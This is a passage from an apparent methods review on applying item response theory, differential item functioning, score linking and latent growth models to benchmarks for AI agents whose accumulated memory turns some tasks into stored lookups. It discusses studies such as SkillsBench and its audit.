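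Repeated runs of one agent can't replace the missing population. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that all responses from one version of a model share the same parameters and training history, and are at best independent draws from that model's range of outputs. Even a thousand runs give only one point on an item's curve, so the regression can't estimate β₁ or β₃. Every run also has the same memory, so the data can't show whether three months of such work normally produce a saved fix or whether this agent saved one by chance.

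A researcher can still find out whether an item has changed for that one agent. Suppose repeated runs show that the agent's success rate on anchor tasks has risen from 50% to 62%, a gain of about 0.5 in log-odds. In the one-parameter model, its success rate on an unchanged item should rise by the same amount in log-odds, for example from 18% to about 27%. If the agent now succeeds on that item 80% of the time, something besides general ability has changed. The researcher can't tell from this comparison how the item would work for a weaker or stronger agent.

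Researchers can also judge an agent's answers against item properties estimated from other models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* estimates the properties of more than 5,000 safety questions from the answers of 192 models. To detect when somebody has altered a model, it uses person-fit statistics, which measure how improbable a pattern of successes and failures is for a test-taker of a given ability. An agent that fails many easy items and solves several hard ones has a poor fit. But the models in Luo and colleagues' study had odd patterns even without memory, so an agent's fit on day 90 means little unless the researcher compares it with that agent's fit on day 1.

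Another approach is to keep the agent the same and change the item. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) studies models that may have seen test questions during training. It gives each model the original question and a paraphrase that requires the same skill, because comparing exposed models with unexposed ones would be misleading when newer models tend to be both more able and more exposed. A model that does better on the original has probably memorised it. Similarly, if an agent does equally well on original and altered tasks on day 1 but better on the originals on day 90, this suggests that it has stored solutions. Rewording alone would not detect stored programs, though, because they could still solve the reworded tasks.

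*Measurement invariance within and between individuals* (Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues, 2014) also applies the strict level of invariance to statistical models of one person's answers over many occasions. These models can work because a person's state varies from day to day, and the researcher sees how the answers vary with it. An agent's ability doesn't vary in this way across repeated runs from a frozen checkpoint. It does vary across many checkpoints, but the agent's memory changes each time, so ability and the items may change together. It might be better to freeze the memory and vary ability deliberately, for instance by limiting how long the agent may reason, though such a limit could also change which skills the task requires.

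### Building a group of agents

It is unclear what a population of agents should consist of. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that researchers haven't settled whether to treat a language model as an individual or a population. If they create individuals by giving the model different personas, the results may depend on which personas they choose. The same applies to agents, and which agents belong in the population depends on the claim being made.

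A group of different models, each tested with an empty and a full memory, covers a wide range of ability, so researchers can use it to test for non-uniform DIF. They can enlarge the group by combining each model with several kinds of agent software. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) gives this approach some support, since it predicts success at coding tasks by adding a component for the model and one for the agent software.

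To measure how often ordinary use leads to a stored solution, a researcher should form the group from copies of one model with separate histories. The researcher starts 50 copies with an empty memory and gives each a different sequence of jobs. The share that end up with a usable program directly estimates π, the chance of a match, even if the copies hardly vary in ability.

Forking one agent takes fewer resources than building a separate history for each run. The researcher copies the agent's memory on day 60 and gives the copies different work for another month. But all the copies inherit whatever the agent stored in the first 60 days, so a program from day 40 affects all of them and counts as one discovery. By the standard formula for clustered samples, n runs in clusters of m carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between runs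 in the same cluster. For 200 runs from 10 histories, with ρ = 0.5, that is about 19 independent runs.

Averages over such a group can also mislead. In *Investigating the Impact of Item Parameter Drift for Item Response Theory Models*, Park, Lee and Xing (2016) analysed 21 anchor items from an international school test in 1999, 2003 and 2007, and found signs of two hidden subgroups of students. Subgroups of agents can differ more sharply. On the Game of 24, GPT-4o stored a solver but Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't. If 20 of 50 histories lead to a solver, a single curve for the group gives a success rate that fits neither the agents with a solver nor those without one.

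A small or uneven group also makes the ability estimates less reliable. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated test results under 18,000 conditions, with item properties and ability distributions taken from six benchmarks. They compared four ways of fitting item response models. Marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples many plausible sets of parameters, are classical methods that need a lot of computation. Variational inference and a neural network are built for large data sets.

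The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable methods ran, but their estimates of item properties and model rankings could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Agents built from five base models are likely to fall into five clusters of ability, so a DIF study of agents would often have the kind of data on which the scalable methods are least reliable. If the researcher has good anchors, simply comparing success rates may be safer than fitting an elaborate model.

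### SkillsBench and its audit

No published study has yet tested each benchmark item for differential item functioning (DIF) as agents accumulate memory. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest real data. It tested agents with and without skills on 87 tasks in areas such as finance, science and cybersecurity. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

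Human experts wrote these skills, which could teach a method for a class of problems but couldn't contain the answer to a particular task. An agent's own notes follow no such rule, and may also be worse. In a further test, three agents wrote their own skills before attempting the tasks, and scored 8 to 12 points lower than they did with no skills. Those agents hadn't learned the skills from past work, so this result doesn't settle how useful accumulated skills would be either. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) adds that skills and memory can both supply a procedure, so researchers can't attribute a gain to either one unless they control memory.

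In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) audited the benchmark. They matched 7,554 runs on 83 tasks into 1,421 cells. Each cell is one agent configuration on one task, with up to three runs in each condition. The average gain from skills, or lift, was 18.7 points.

Zhang and Long used a permutation test to find which lifts were larger than chance would explain. If a skill has no effect, the labels "with skill" and "without skill" are arbitrary. They therefore shuffled the labels within each cell, recalculated the task's average lift, and repeated this 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a lift at least as far from zero as the real one. The test doesn't require the data to follow a particular distribution, but it assumes that no temporary fault, such as a server failure, affected several runs in one condition together.

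Six runs of one task in one configuration, three with the skill and three without, are too few to show clearly whether the task has changed. There are 20 ways to assign the condition labels to six runs. Even if the agent fails every time without the skill and succeeds every time with it, 2 of the 20 assignments give a difference that large, so p = 0.1. Detecting a change therefore requires pooling a task's results across many configurations. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 10%, skills significantly raised success on 26 of the 83 tasks and significantly lowered it on none.

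Skills could lower scores on some tasks without the test detecting it. Zhang and Long estimate that with three runs per condition and 18 configurations, a true loss must exceed about 24 points before a test has an 80% chance of detecting it. With ten runs per condition, the figure is about 13 points. Li and colleagues had reported lower scores with skills on 13 tasks, by at most 7.4 points, so the data could neither confirm nor exclude losses that small.

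Many cells also had no room to change in one direction:

| Success without the skill | Cells | Worse with the skill | No change | Better with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 823 | 0 | 458 | 365 |
| Sometimes | 339 | 103 | 54 | 182 |
| Always | 259 | 66 | 193 | 0 |

In 58% of cells, the agent failed every run without the skill, so its score couldn't fall. In another 18%, it succeeded in every run without the skill, so its score couldn't rise. An item that the agent always fails on day 1 can therefore show a large gain from memory but no harm, even if the stored advice is poor.

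Chance also makes unusual results look more extreme than they are. When Zhang and Long selected the cells that had got worse with skills, the average loss was 56 points, but the same cells lost only 10 points on runs held back from the selection. Researchers should likewise use one set of runs to find changed items and another to measure how much they changed.

### When the memory supplies what the grader wants

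In three of the tasks, skills raised success by an average of 74.6 points. Zhang and Long read the source code and found that the grader required something that was in the skill but not in the task description.

In one task, the agent has to find how far an earthquake was from the edge of a tectonic plate. The grader accepts only answers within 0.01 kilometres of its own, which depends on a particular map projection. Three ways of measuring the distance gave about 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 kilometres, and only the middle one passed. The right projection is in the skill but not in the task description. In another task, the agent has to put formulas in a spreadsheet, but the grader reads only results that a program has already calculated and saved. A workbook that had been recalculated before saving passed all six tests, while one with identical formulas that hadn't been recalculated passed three.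 In the third task, the agent counts flood days, and only the skill defines a flood.

These tasks made up 4% of the cells and 18% of the total lift. Without them, the average lift falls from 18.7 to 16.1 points. It is unclear how much of the 74.6 points came from the missing requirement, because the skills also contained useful general guidance and nobody has rerun the agents with a complete task description.

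An agent could learn such a requirement if it saw its grades. Opportunities to do so may be common, since *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that nearly 9% of the items in GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, have errors. In one, the grader accepts "$7" but rejects "$7.00". A DIF test would flag an item like this once agents had learned to write "$7", but the flag wouldn't show whether the item was a better test before or after they learned. On day 1, the earthquake task mostly tests whether the agent happens to choose the right projection. Once the agent knows the projection, the task may be a better test of calculation.

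The comparison also depends on the agent starting without any skills in the skill-free runs. But OpenHands, one of the programs that ran the agents, has 48 skills of its own, and reviewers found them listed in four of the six supposedly skill-free runs they inspected.

### Why a lift is not yet DIF

Zhang and Long's permutation test checks whether a skill had any effect on a task, whereas a DIF test must check whether the effect differed from what a general rise in ability would produce. If skills had raised every agent's ability by the same amount, all 83 tasks could show a significant improvement with no DIF in any of them.

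The average success rate in the audit rose from 30% to 49%, or about 0.8 in log-odds. A uniform gain in ability of that size would raise a task with 5% success to about 10%, and one with 50% success to about 69%. The second task would gain many more percentage points, although neither task had changed. The three tasks with hidden requirements went from 5% to 80%, a shift of 4.3 in log-odds. They therefore stand out even after subtracting the average gain, while a task that rose from 50% to 69% would not. This calculation is crude because it averages over agents of very different ability, and because the unusual tasks contribute to the 0.8.

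*CurveShift* (2026) documents a similar mistake in the study of AI progress. An apparent shift in recent gains towards harder tasks suggested that systems had acquired a special ability to solve them. A single rise in general ability reproduced most of the pattern, because easy tasks were already near their ceiling and items differ in discrimination. To test the SkillsBench data properly for DIF, a researcher would need to run tasks for which the skills are irrelevant, with the same skills installed, to estimate how much general ability had risen.

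### The same memory in five models

A memory can make an item easier for one model but not for another. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, gave five models access to the same records of 300 past repairs. For each of 99 software faults, the agent received a one-page summary of the record that a search had picked as most relevant. In a separate condition, the agents received a summary of the record that the benchmark's creators had marked as related.

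| Model | Solved with no memory | Solved with the retrieved summary | Solved with the marked record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 24 | 23 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 27 | 26 |
| Opus 4.6 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Opus 4.8 | 47 | 39 | 42 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52 | 50 | 50 |

The three weaker models solved one to four more tasks with the retrieved summary, but the two strongest solved fewer. Poor search can't fully explain the decline, because both strong models also did worse with the marked record. Chen and colleagues suggest that the summary helps a mid-level agent orient itself, but replaces the reasoning of an agent that would have found the fault by itself.

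The table covers one run of each model, and with so few tasks, chance can affect the results. Sonnet 4.5 solved 23, 26 and 25 tasks in three runs with no memory, so the changes of one or two tasks mean little. Opus 4.8's loss of eight tasks is less likely to be due to chance, but that result also needs repeating.

If the pattern is real, it resembles the lookup formula with imperfect matches, and β₃ in the regression would be negative. A researcher who tested only Haiku 4.5 would conclude that memory made the benchmark easier, while one who tested only Opus 4.8 would conclude that memory made it harder.

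Other memories don't follow this pattern. The retail memory that Yu and colleagues built helped two stronger models. In SkillsBench, the weakest configuration gained the least, 4.1 points. The difference may arise partly because the retail memory corrected a habit that strong models shared, while a summary of someone else's repair does little for a model that can already find the fault.

Chen and colleagues report totals for each model, which can't show whether the summaries affected only a few items or the agents' performance in general. To tell these apart, a researcher would need each model's results on each task, from several runs in both conditions. The tasks would also need to include some to which none of the 300 records is relevant.

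## How can scores from different checkpoints be put on one scale?

A researcher can compare an item on day 1 with the same item on day 90 only if both ability estimates use the same scale. Separate fits of an item response model each have their own zero and unit, so an agent with θ = 0.3 on both days may still have improved a great deal. Psychometricians call the step that puts the estimates on one scale linking. It takes only two numbers, but to find them the researcher has to know which items have stayed the same.

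### Why each fit has its own zero and unit

In the two-parameter model, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)). Suppose a researcher multiplies every ability and every difficulty by A, adds B to each, and divides every discrimination by A:

θ* = Aθ + B, b* = Ab + B, a* = a / A.

Then a*(θ* − b*) = a(θ − b), so both sets of numbers predict the same success rates, and no amount of data can distinguish between them. *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* argues that this is the fundamental reason for linking. The traditional explanation was that ability scales, like temperature scales, have an arbitrary zero and unit.

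Software sets the scale by convention, often by giving the agents in the sample an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If 200 agents all improve by day 90, fitting the model to their new scores resets their average to 0, and the improvement appears as a drop in the difficulty of every item. According to *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration*, the two scales differ only by the constants A and B as long as the same model holds for both groups.

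### Linking through common items

To find A and B, a researcher needs something that both fits share and that hasn't changed. In the common-item design, this is a set of anchor items.

Mean-sigma linking uses the mean M and standard deviation S of the anchors' difficulties in each fit:

A = S₁ / S₉₀, B = M₁ − A × M₉₀.

For example, three anchors might have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in the day-1 fit and −1.2, −0.4 and 0.4 in the day-90 fit. Their spread is 1.25 times as large in the day-1 fit, so A = 1.25 and B = 0 − 1.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5. The average day-90 agent, whose ability is 0 in the day-90 fit, therefore has an ability of 0.5 on the day-1 scale. In the one-parameter model, A is always 1 and B is the anchors' mean difficulty in the day-1 fit minus their mean difficulty in the day-90 fit, which is called mean linking.

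Mean-sigma linking gives a poorly estimated difficulty the same weight as a good one. Characteristic-curve methods instead choose the A and B that bring the anchors' whole curves as close together as possible. Haebara linking compares the curves item by item:

H(A, B) = Σⱼ ∫ [Pⱼ,₁(θ) − Pⱼ,₉₀((θ − B) / A)]² w(θ) dθ.

Stocking–Lord linking adds the curves up first and compares the totals:

S(A, B) = ∫ [Σⱼ Pⱼ,₁(θ) − Σⱼ Pⱼ,₉₀((θ − B) / A)]² w(θ) dθ.

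Here Pⱼ,₁ and Pⱼ,₉₀ are item j's curves in the two fits, and w(θ) sets how much each level of ability counts. *Estimating Trends With Differential Item Functioning* cites simulations in which bell-shaped weights gave the most accurate Haebara links, because estimates are most precise near the middle of the scale. In Stocking–Lord linking, an anchor that has become easier can cancel out one that has become harder. *Bias-reduced Haebara and Stocking-Lord linking* (Robitzsch, 2024) points out that DIF in the anchors can bias both methods, mainly in the estimated spread of ability and to a smaller extent in the average.

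Joint calibration fits both checkpoints in a single model, with one set of parameters for each anchor and an average ability that may differ between checkpoints. It needs no linking constants unless the results must also match an older scale. *Establishing a common metric for patient-reported outcomes in cancer patients* fitted several questionnaires jointly and then used Stocking–Lord constants to move the results to an established scale. A joint fit still depends on the anchors, because it forces their parameters to be equal at both checkpoints even if they actually differ.

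Test-takers can also serve as the link. In *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing*, the same people took both forms of an exam, and the linking constants came from the means and standard deviations of their abilities. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) split the items of large benchmarks into subsets, fitted each subset separately, and joined the subsets through more than 3,000 language models, all of which had answered every item. This works because the models don't change between subsets. Using agents to link two checkpoints would define their growth as zero, even though they have changed.

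### When anchors become lookups

Suppose ten anchors join the two checkpoints, and true ability has risen by 0.5 logits, the unit of log-odds. In the one-parameter model, every sound anchor then looks 0.5 logits easier on day 90. But two of the ten have become lookups and look 3 logits easier still, a total shift of 3.5. Mean linking averages the ten shifts:

(8 × 0.5 + 2 × 3.5) / 10 = 1.1.

This is more than twice the real gain. For an agent that solved half of a set of tasks on day 1, it implies a success rate of 75%, when the real rate is 62%. The eight sound anchors also appear to have become 0.6 logits harder, which is pseudo-DIF. The median of the ten shifts gives the correct gain of 0.5 logits.

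| Anchors that have become lookups | Gain by mean linking | Gain by the median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 of 10 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 of 10 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 of 10 | 2.0 | anything from 0.5 to 3.5 |
| 6 of 10 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 of 10 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The median gives the right answer as long as most anchors are sound, but it fails abruptly once most are not. When six of the ten anchors are lookups, the median gives a gain of 3.5, which is a worse estimate than the mean, and the four sound anchors appear to have become 3 logits harder. If all ten have changed, no method can recover the true gain from the responses, because an equal shift in every item produces the same results as a rise in ability.

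Random error makes the median slightly less reliable than the table suggests. If each anchor's shift has an error with a standard deviation of 0.3, two lookups raise the median to about 0.6 on average, because their shifts are always the two largest. Mean-sigma linking is less accurate because it also gets the unit wrong. If the ten difficulties are evenly spaced from −2.25 to 2.25 and the two hardest anchors become the lookups, the spread of difficulties shrinks. The estimate of A is then 1.37 instead of 1, and the estimated average gain is 1.5.

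Using the median means assuming that most items haven't changed, as Wallin and Huang (2026) explain in *Differential Item Functioning*. In their example, three of five items are unchanged and the other two are easier for one group, by 0.6 and 0.8 logits. If a researcher uses the item with the 0.8 shift as the anchor, that group's average ability appears 0.8 higher and the three unchanged items appear 0.8 harder for it. This description predicts the same responses as the original. The median recovers the original because it is the value of c that minimises Σ|δⱼ − c|, where δⱼ is the shift in item j. (When discriminations differ, a weighted median does the same.) The responses can't confirm that most items are unchanged, because they show only how items have moved relative to one another. In the example with ten anchors, the responses fit either two items having become easier or eight having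 become harder.

Other methods that don't need anchors chosen in advance make similar assumptions. The alignment method, which looks for the scale on which the items differ least between groups, makes a stricter assumption than the method *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) proposes. Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF in a single direction among the field's unresolved problems. An agent that has stored solutions to most of a benchmark would produce this kind of DIF.

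### Robust linking in a changing item bank

The Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, generates items automatically and recalibrates them often. Refitting all past responses each time takes a lot of computation, so *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) fits each quarter separately and links it to a reference quarter. The paper tests this method on four quarters, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers.

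Their link is a robust version of Haebara's that replaces the squared loss with a pseudo-Huber loss. This loss is roughly quadratic for small gaps between two curves and roughly linear for large ones, so a few badly shifted anchors have less influence. Anchors with more responses get more weight. Each fit produces many plausible sets of item parameters, and the researchers solve for A and B separately in 200 of them, so the uncertainty about the link carries over into the final estimates.

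Before linking, they remove any anchor whose parameters have not settled, meaning that several runs of the fitting procedure disagree on them. They then compute a provisional mean-sigma link and, up to five times, remove the tenth of the anchors furthest from it and recompute it.

The method requires only that the anchors are unchanged as a set, whereas carrying each item's old difficulty forward assumes that every item has stayed the same. Even so, shifts in individual items must roughly cancel out or be rare enough for the robust loss to discount them. Stored solutions mostly shift items in the same direction, so those shifts are unlikely to cancel out.

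Jewsbury and colleagues checked their results against a single fit to all four quarters. Item difficulties from the two analyses correlated at 0.998, and average abilities differed by at most 0.08, so the less demanding method reproduces the full analysis very well. This agreement doesn't show that the anchors were sound, because the full analysis gives each item one set of parameters for the whole year, and a general drift would also appear in it as a change in ability. The method also assumes that each quarter has different test-takers, whereas a study of checkpoints tests the same agents twice.

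### The circularity of choosing anchors

Removing the anchors that fit a link worst is circular, because the link is calculated from those same anchors. If two of the ten anchors are lookups, the average shift is 1.1 logits. The lookups lie 2.4 logits from that average and the sound anchors only 0.6, so the procedure correctly removes the lookups first. If six are lookups, the average is 2.3. The sound anchors then lie 1.8 logits away and the lookups 1.2, so the procedure discards the four sound anchors, leaving six lookups that all show a gain of 3.5. Wallin and Huang warn that a stable final set of anchors isn't necessarily unchanged.

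The same issue arose in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, which tested about 100 language models on translated mathematics problems. A model may be weaker in Swahili than in English, just as an agent may be stronger on day 90 than on day 1, so the researchers needed anchors to separate weaker models from harder translations. They chose the 63 problems whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. After linking, an average of 48% of the other problems differed significantly in difficulty from the English version, and the mean shift among all the problems tested was 1.14 logits. On a set of exam questions, 32% differed, with a mean shift of 1.50 logits.

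These figures depend on anchors that were chosen using the same responses. A stable rank shows that a problem kept its place among the others, but not that its difficulty stayed the same. If translation into Swahili made every problem 1 logit harder, no rank would change, and the whole effect would appear as lower ability after linking. The choice of anchors also affects the percentages, because the procedure can't flag an anchor. The 48% is a share of 187 problems, and would be about 36% as a share of all 250.

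The researchers tested only for changes in difficulty, because the items' discriminations agreed so little between languages that they could not find a set of anchor items for them. A study of agents' memory might well have the same problem, since looking up answers flattens an item's curve and so lowers its discrimination.

### Evidence from outside the scores

To break the circle, a researcher needs grounds for trusting an anchor that don't come from its scores.

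One option is to keep some test items out of the agent's memory by running them only on copies of the agent and deleting the copies afterwards. But the agent may still encounter a nearly identical task in its normal work, and a program it has stored can solve items it has never seen.

Newly written items protect better against stored answers, because nobody can have saved the solution to a task that didn't exist. But a stored program may still fit them, and their difficulty is unknown. *Agent psychometrics* tested how well difficulty can be predicted from a coding task's description, tests, reference solution and surrounding code. On two benchmarks left out of the training data, the best predictions ranked a successful run above a failed one 70% and 74% of the time. A model fitted to the actual results did so 91% of the time on both. The predictions are therefore too rough to use as an anchor.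 The researcher can measure difficulty better by running the day-1 checkpoint on old and new items together.

Retrieval logs show which items the agent answered without reading anything relevant from its memory. These items are natural candidates for anchors, but memory can still affect the answers in ways the logs don't record, such as through general notes that the agent receives with every task. If an agent searches its memory only when it is stuck, the items without a retrieval will also mostly be ones it finds easy.

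Psychometricians face a similar problem with records of how people work through a test. Wallin and Huang explain that the gap between two groups may shrink when a researcher compares only people with the same recorded behaviour, but this doesn't prove the behaviour caused the gap. The comparison also requires both groups to show the behaviour. On day 1 agents retrieve nothing because the memory is empty, so a researcher can use the logs to compare them with day-90 agents only on items that the day-90 agents also answered without retrieval.

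The researcher can also run a cold-start copy of the agent alongside the day-90 agent. The copy's ability hasn't changed, so it can serve as a common test-taker. If it now does better on an item by more than chance would explain, something outside the agent has changed, such as the grader or a website that the task uses. But the researcher can't use a copy without memory to identify which items memory has made easier, so the difference between its score and the day-90 agent's still combines greater ability with lookup. The copy must run on exactly the same model, which may be hard to guarantee if another company hosts it. A single copy can fix only the zero of the scale, so the researcher needs copies of several agents with different abilities to fix the unit as well.

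The methods have different weaknesses, so they work better together. A good anchor would be a sealed item for which the agent retrieved nothing relevant and on which the cold-start copy scores the same as before. The researcher should set the rules for choosing anchors before seeing the day-90 scores, then repeat the linking with other defensible sets of anchors. Wallin and Huang advise reporting the disagreement when plausible assumptions lead to different results. If the sealed anchors give a gain of 0.5 and the full set gives 1.1, any growth curve fitted to the linked scores should show both results.

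### A single term for memory

Another approach is to treat memory as one more component of the agent's ability. *Agent psychometrics* does this with the scaffold. It gives the chance that model m with scaffold s solves task j as

P = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ),

where βⱼ is the task's difficulty. The same models and scaffolds recur in different combinations, so the formula can join leaderboards that have few complete agents in common. It has no term for accumulated memory, but a researcher could add one:

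P = σ(θₘ + θₛ + μ − βⱼ),

where μ is the benefit of the memory and equals 0 when the memory is empty. The log-odds of success with memory, minus the log-odds without it, is then always μ. The formula therefore assumes that memory helps equally, in logits, on every task and for every model. It leaves no room for DIF.

If this assumption is wrong, the formula can mispredict success on individual tasks. Suppose the agent solves each of the ten anchors half the time with an empty memory. If the researcher keeps the day-1 difficulties, the best-fitting μ is about 0.8, which predicts 69% success on every anchor. The true rates are 62% on eight of them and 97% on the two lookups. The assumption about models is also doubtful, because Chen and colleagues found that summaries of past repairs seemed to help weaker models but not stronger ones. Adding a separate memory effect for each task would make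 the formula more realistic, but the researcher would then need anchors again to separate those effects from μ.

*Agent psychometrics* supports using the original formula to predict results. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, the formula predicted held-out results almost as well as a statistical model with a separate ability for every agent. It also worked for new combinations of a model and a scaffold that had each appeared elsewhere in the data. Its predictions ranked a successful run above a failed one 93% of the time, compared with 85% for predictions from each task's average success rate.

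The evidence that the model's and scaffold's abilities add together is weaker. The researchers tried several other formulas, including one that uses only the larger of the two abilities, so that a scaffold makes no difference unless its ability exceeds the model's. This formula scored 0.937 on held-out results, against 0.939 for the sum, so the two predict almost equally well despite describing very different effects of a scaffold. The score measures only whether the predictions put runs in the right order, and it would hardly change if memory had turned a few tasks into lookups.

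In an analysis of four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once. For such a scaffold, θₛ can take whatever value fits its one combination, so the data can't show whether the scaffold helps different models equally. In a further check on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the researchers found a correlation of 0.974 between the models' abilities estimated from the full data and those estimated from runs that all used the same scaffold. But the full data include those same runs, and each model had been tested with only about three scaffolds on average, which the researchers say may explain the high correlation. They also caution that model and scaffold abilities may stop being independent as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

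None of these checks varied what an agent had stored. To test whether a single term can account for memory, a researcher could run several models with the memory empty and with it full, on sealed tasks and on tasks whose solutions are known to be in the full memory. If filling the memory raises the log-odds of success more on the tasks with stored solutions, one value of μ can't describe both kinds of task.

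## What does a rising score curve show if the items have changed?

An agent's benchmark score can climb month after month while its ability to solve unfamiliar tasks stays the same. Suppose a company tests an agent every month on the same 100 tasks, with the memory frozen during each test. The tasks are equally hard, and the agent succeeds half the time when it has to work one out. Each month it also acquires usable solutions to another 20 of the tasks, and a lookup succeeds 95% of the time. After one month its expected score is

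0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%.

After two months it is 68%, and after three months 77%.

With a one-parameter model that keeps the difficulties from month 0, these scores translate into apparent ability gains of 0.36, 0.75 and 1.21 logits. Because the tasks are equally hard, the ability estimate is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. The real gain is zero, but the false gain appears to accelerate because a 9-point increase corresponds to more logits the closer the score is to 100%.

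The opposite error is just as easy to make. Suppose the agent stops storing new solutions after month 3, but its improving general notes raise its ability by 0.5 logits a month.

| Month | Tasks with a stored solution | Success on the other tasks | Score | Ability inferred from the score | Actual ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 50% | 59% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 50% | 68% | 0.75 | 0 |
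| 3 | 60 | 50% | 77% | 1.21 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 62% | 82% | 1.51 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 60 | 73% | 86% | 1.84 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 60 | 82% | 90% | 2.16 | 1.5 |

The score rises by 27 points in the first three months, when the agent's ability doesn't grow, and by only 13 in the next three, when it does. By then, sixty tasks are already at their ceiling of 95%, so only the other 40 can show the improvement. Anyone who looked at the score curve alone would conclude that the agent's learning slowed after month 3, although its ability only began to grow then.

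### What a growth model assumes

Researchers who study change in people often fit a latent growth model, which describes each person's path by a level and a slope. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, sets out the basic form. Written for agents, it is

yᵢₜ = Lᵢ + Sᵢmₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here yᵢₜ is the score of agent i at checkpoint t, and mₜ is the number of months since the start. Lᵢ is the agent's level at month 0, Sᵢ is its rate of change, and εᵢₜ is an error specific to that checkpoint, caused for example by problems with a website that several tasks depend on. For a group of agents, such as 50 copies with separate histories, the model also estimates the average level and rate of change, and how much each varies between agents.

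The scores from months 0 to 3 fit this model exactly, with a level of 50 and a slope of 9 points a month. A good fit therefore shows only that the scores lie close to a line.

A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem. Mohiyeddini recommends piecewise models for changes that happen in phases. These fit separate slopes before and after a turning point, called a knot. With a knot at month 3, the model would show the agent gaining 9 points a month before the knot and about 4 points a month after it, although its ability didn't grow before the knot and grew by 0.5 logits a month after it. As Mohiyeddini warns, a piecewise model requires a measure that works the same way throughout, and a poor measure invalidates its slopes just as it invalidates a simple before-and-after difference.

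The second-order version of the model can check this requirement. Instead of taking one score per occasion, it measures the ability at each occasion through several items and then fits the growth curve to the abilities:

yᵢⱼₜ = τⱼₜ + λⱼₜθᵢₜ + rᵢⱼₜ

θᵢₜ = Lᵢ + Sᵢmₜ + ζᵢₜ

The first line is the factor model, with an intercept τ and a loading λ for each item j at each checkpoint. In the second line, L and S now describe ability, and ζ is the occasion error. For pass/fail tasks, an item response model replaces the first line.

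If an item's loading stays the same, its average score changes between months 0 and 3 by

(τⱼ₃ − τⱼ₀) + λⱼ × 3S,

where S is the average slope. A rise can therefore come from the intercept or from growth, which is why interpreting the slope as growth requires scalar invariance.

Partial scalar invariance can be enough to estimate change. The researcher holds the loadings and intercepts of some items equal across occasions and lets the rest vary, so the slope depends only on the items held equal. In the worked case, holding the 40 tasks without a stored solution equal gives the correct gain of zero by month 3. Holding the other 60 equal gives a gain of 2.94 logits and makes the 40 unchanged tasks appear 2.94 logits harder. Both versions predict the same success rates, so choosing between them requires the same outside evidence as choosing anchors for linking.

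Studies of people show how this works in practice. In *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the international spinal cord injury quality of life*, 218 patients answered a short questionnaire three times during inpatient rehabilitation. Holding all the intercepts equal across assessments made the model fit significantly worse. After the researchers freed one intercept, for satisfaction with physical health at the first assessment, the loss of fit was no longer significant. *Measurement bias detection with Kronecker product restricted models for multivariate longitudinal data* covers thirteen measurement occasions. Freeing the parameters involved in three cases of bias removed about 70% of the misfit, but by a strict test the model still fitted worse than one without equality constraints.

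A partial model can also depend on a single item. In *Sedentary behavior, body image, physical activity enjoyment, and life satisfaction*, a study of college students over three waves, only one of the five life-satisfaction items kept both its loading and its intercept equal across waves. If that item had drifted, the estimated change in life satisfaction would be wrong. On the scale for enjoyment of physical activity, even partial scalar invariance failed, so the study does not compare averages over time.

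*Measurement invariance, the lack thereof, and modeling change* (Edwards, Houts and Wirth, 2017) simulated tests whose items had changed, including one given repeatedly over time, and found that wrongly assuming invariance can distort both the scores and the conclusions researchers draw from them. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* cites a real example, a 2016 study in which the factor structure and item parameters of several widely used depression scales changed between assessments, so a falling total may not reflect only a change in depression.

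### Separate curves and bounds

Plotting separate curves for tasks with a stored solution, related new tasks and unrelated new tasks removes much of the ambiguity. For the agent in the worked case, success on unrelated new tasks of the same difficulty would stay at 50% until month 3 and then rise to 82%, if the improved notes help with those tasks too. This curve shows when the ability grew, which can't be seen from the overall score.

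A researcher shouldn't move tasks between the curves as the agent's memory grows. Suppose the agent succeeds on three new tasks 30%, 50% and 70% of the time, and on each of two familiar tasks 90% of the time. If the researcher reclassifies the 70% task as familiar, the average for new tasks falls from 50% to 40% and the average for familiar tasks falls from 90% to 83%, although no success rate has changed. It is safer to group the tasks once, by what the memory holds at the last checkpoint, and keep those groups for the whole period.

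Splitting the benchmark also makes each curve noisier. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error of a single run is 5 points with 100 tasks and nearly 9 with 33. A monthly change of 4 points on the smaller set would be hard to distinguish from noise without repeated runs.

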